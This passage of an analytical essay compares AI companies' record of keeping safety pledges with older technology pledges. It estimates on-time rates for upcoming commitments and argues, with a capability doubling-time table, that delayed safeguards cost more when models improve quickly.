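AI companies have done better so far. Of the 15 pooled pledges, companies kept two of the eight older ones on time (25 percent) and four of the seven AI pledges (57 percent). The Seoul signers' rate was almost the same, at 56 percent.

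The comparison is weak evidence about the companies, however, because the two groups of pledges are so different. The older ones include famous failures that took years. Six of the seven AI pledges are Anthropic's own goals, with deadlines of about eight months or less, and the Seoul signers only had to publish a document. Google also kept the one older pledge in the table with a deadline of a few weeks, its 1 percent cookie test.

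The older record is still useful for AI pledges with shorter deadlines, which can be compared with older pledges that also had short deadlines. Similarly, AI pledges covered by new laws such as California's SB 53 can be compared with older pledges that a regulator could enforce. OpenAI filled its board seat before a legal deadline, and older technology companies also behave differently when a regulator can punish them.

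Some argue that AI companies are more likely to keep safety pledges because their staff are unusually safety-minded. Employees who joined because of a safety promise may protest or leave if their employer breaks it, and a company competing for a few hundred top researchers has reason to avoid losing them. But such staff did not stop OpenAI from disbanding its superalignment team, which had been short of computing power. Committed staff probably help most with promises that need effort and attention, and least with those that compete with products for scarce resources such as computing power.

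Outside evaluators could make a difference that the older record doesn't reflect, since only the British regulator and its appointed monitor had similar access to Google's cookie project. Evaluators would most reliably make the tally more accurate, because someone inside a company could often tell whether it had ignored a promise or kept it quietly. It is less certain that they would also make companies keep more promises. In the chemical industry, outside certification had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents.

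Some of the evidence suggests that AI pledges will be kept less often. Google and Meta, which made several of the older pledges, also build advanced AI, so part of the record is their own. Competition is also stronger in AI. Google could postpone its cookie removal for years without losing its hold on the browser market, and going ahead a few months early would have carried little risk. AI companies believe that a few months can decide who leads, which makes it harder to keep any promise that uses up researchers or computing power. Anthropic said competition was its main reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary promises do little to change whole markets and supply chains, so even a well-meaning company may fail when it needs others to act too.

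None of the AI pledges scored so far required an expensive result more than a year ahead. The first two of that kind, Anthropic's goal on security improvements and OpenAI's computing pledge, come due in July 2027. OpenAI appears to have dropped its pledge already.

For Anthropic's security goal, which had a 16-month deadline, the closest older cases are Google's cookie removal and Microsoft's two email promises. The companies kept none of the three on time, so the estimate is 1/5, or 20 percent. Starting instead from the emissions study, with a = 6 and b = 4, gives 6/13, or 46 percent. The higher figure seems more accurate, because Anthropic controls more of the work than Google or Microsoft did and has been meeting most of its shorter-term goals. But the two estimates differ almost entirely because of the choice of reference class, and three cases are too few to show which choice is right.

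### Why the same delay matters more in AI

A forecast should estimate the harm a delay is likely to cause as well as how long it will last. Microsoft retired its old email login 27 months late, and customers faced much the same weakness throughout the delay. A late AI safeguard, however, may have to work on a much more capable model than it was designed for.

If some dangerous capability doubles every d months, a delay of t months multiplies it by 2^(t/d) before the safeguard arrives:

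| Doubling time | Growth during a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period. Real capabilities don't grow this smoothly, and a model twice as good at a test isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Still, a delay covers more progress when the pace is faster, and the pace has been rising. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-month delay now covers about as much progress as a 12-month delay did then.

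Counting the models released during a delay is a more practical way to measure it. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about four months in 2026. A safeguard that was 138 days late, as Anthropic's secure research environment was, could have arrived after all three releases. The harm would be smaller if the company held back each model until the safeguard was ready, because the delay would then mostly hurt the company instead of the public.

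Anthropic took about 4.2 times as long as planned on that research environment. If a company overran its 28 days for hiring an auditor by the same proportion, it would hire one around 31 March 2027, about three months late. That delay would be short compared with those for the older pledges, but an AI company could release one or more new models in that time with no auditor to check its controls.
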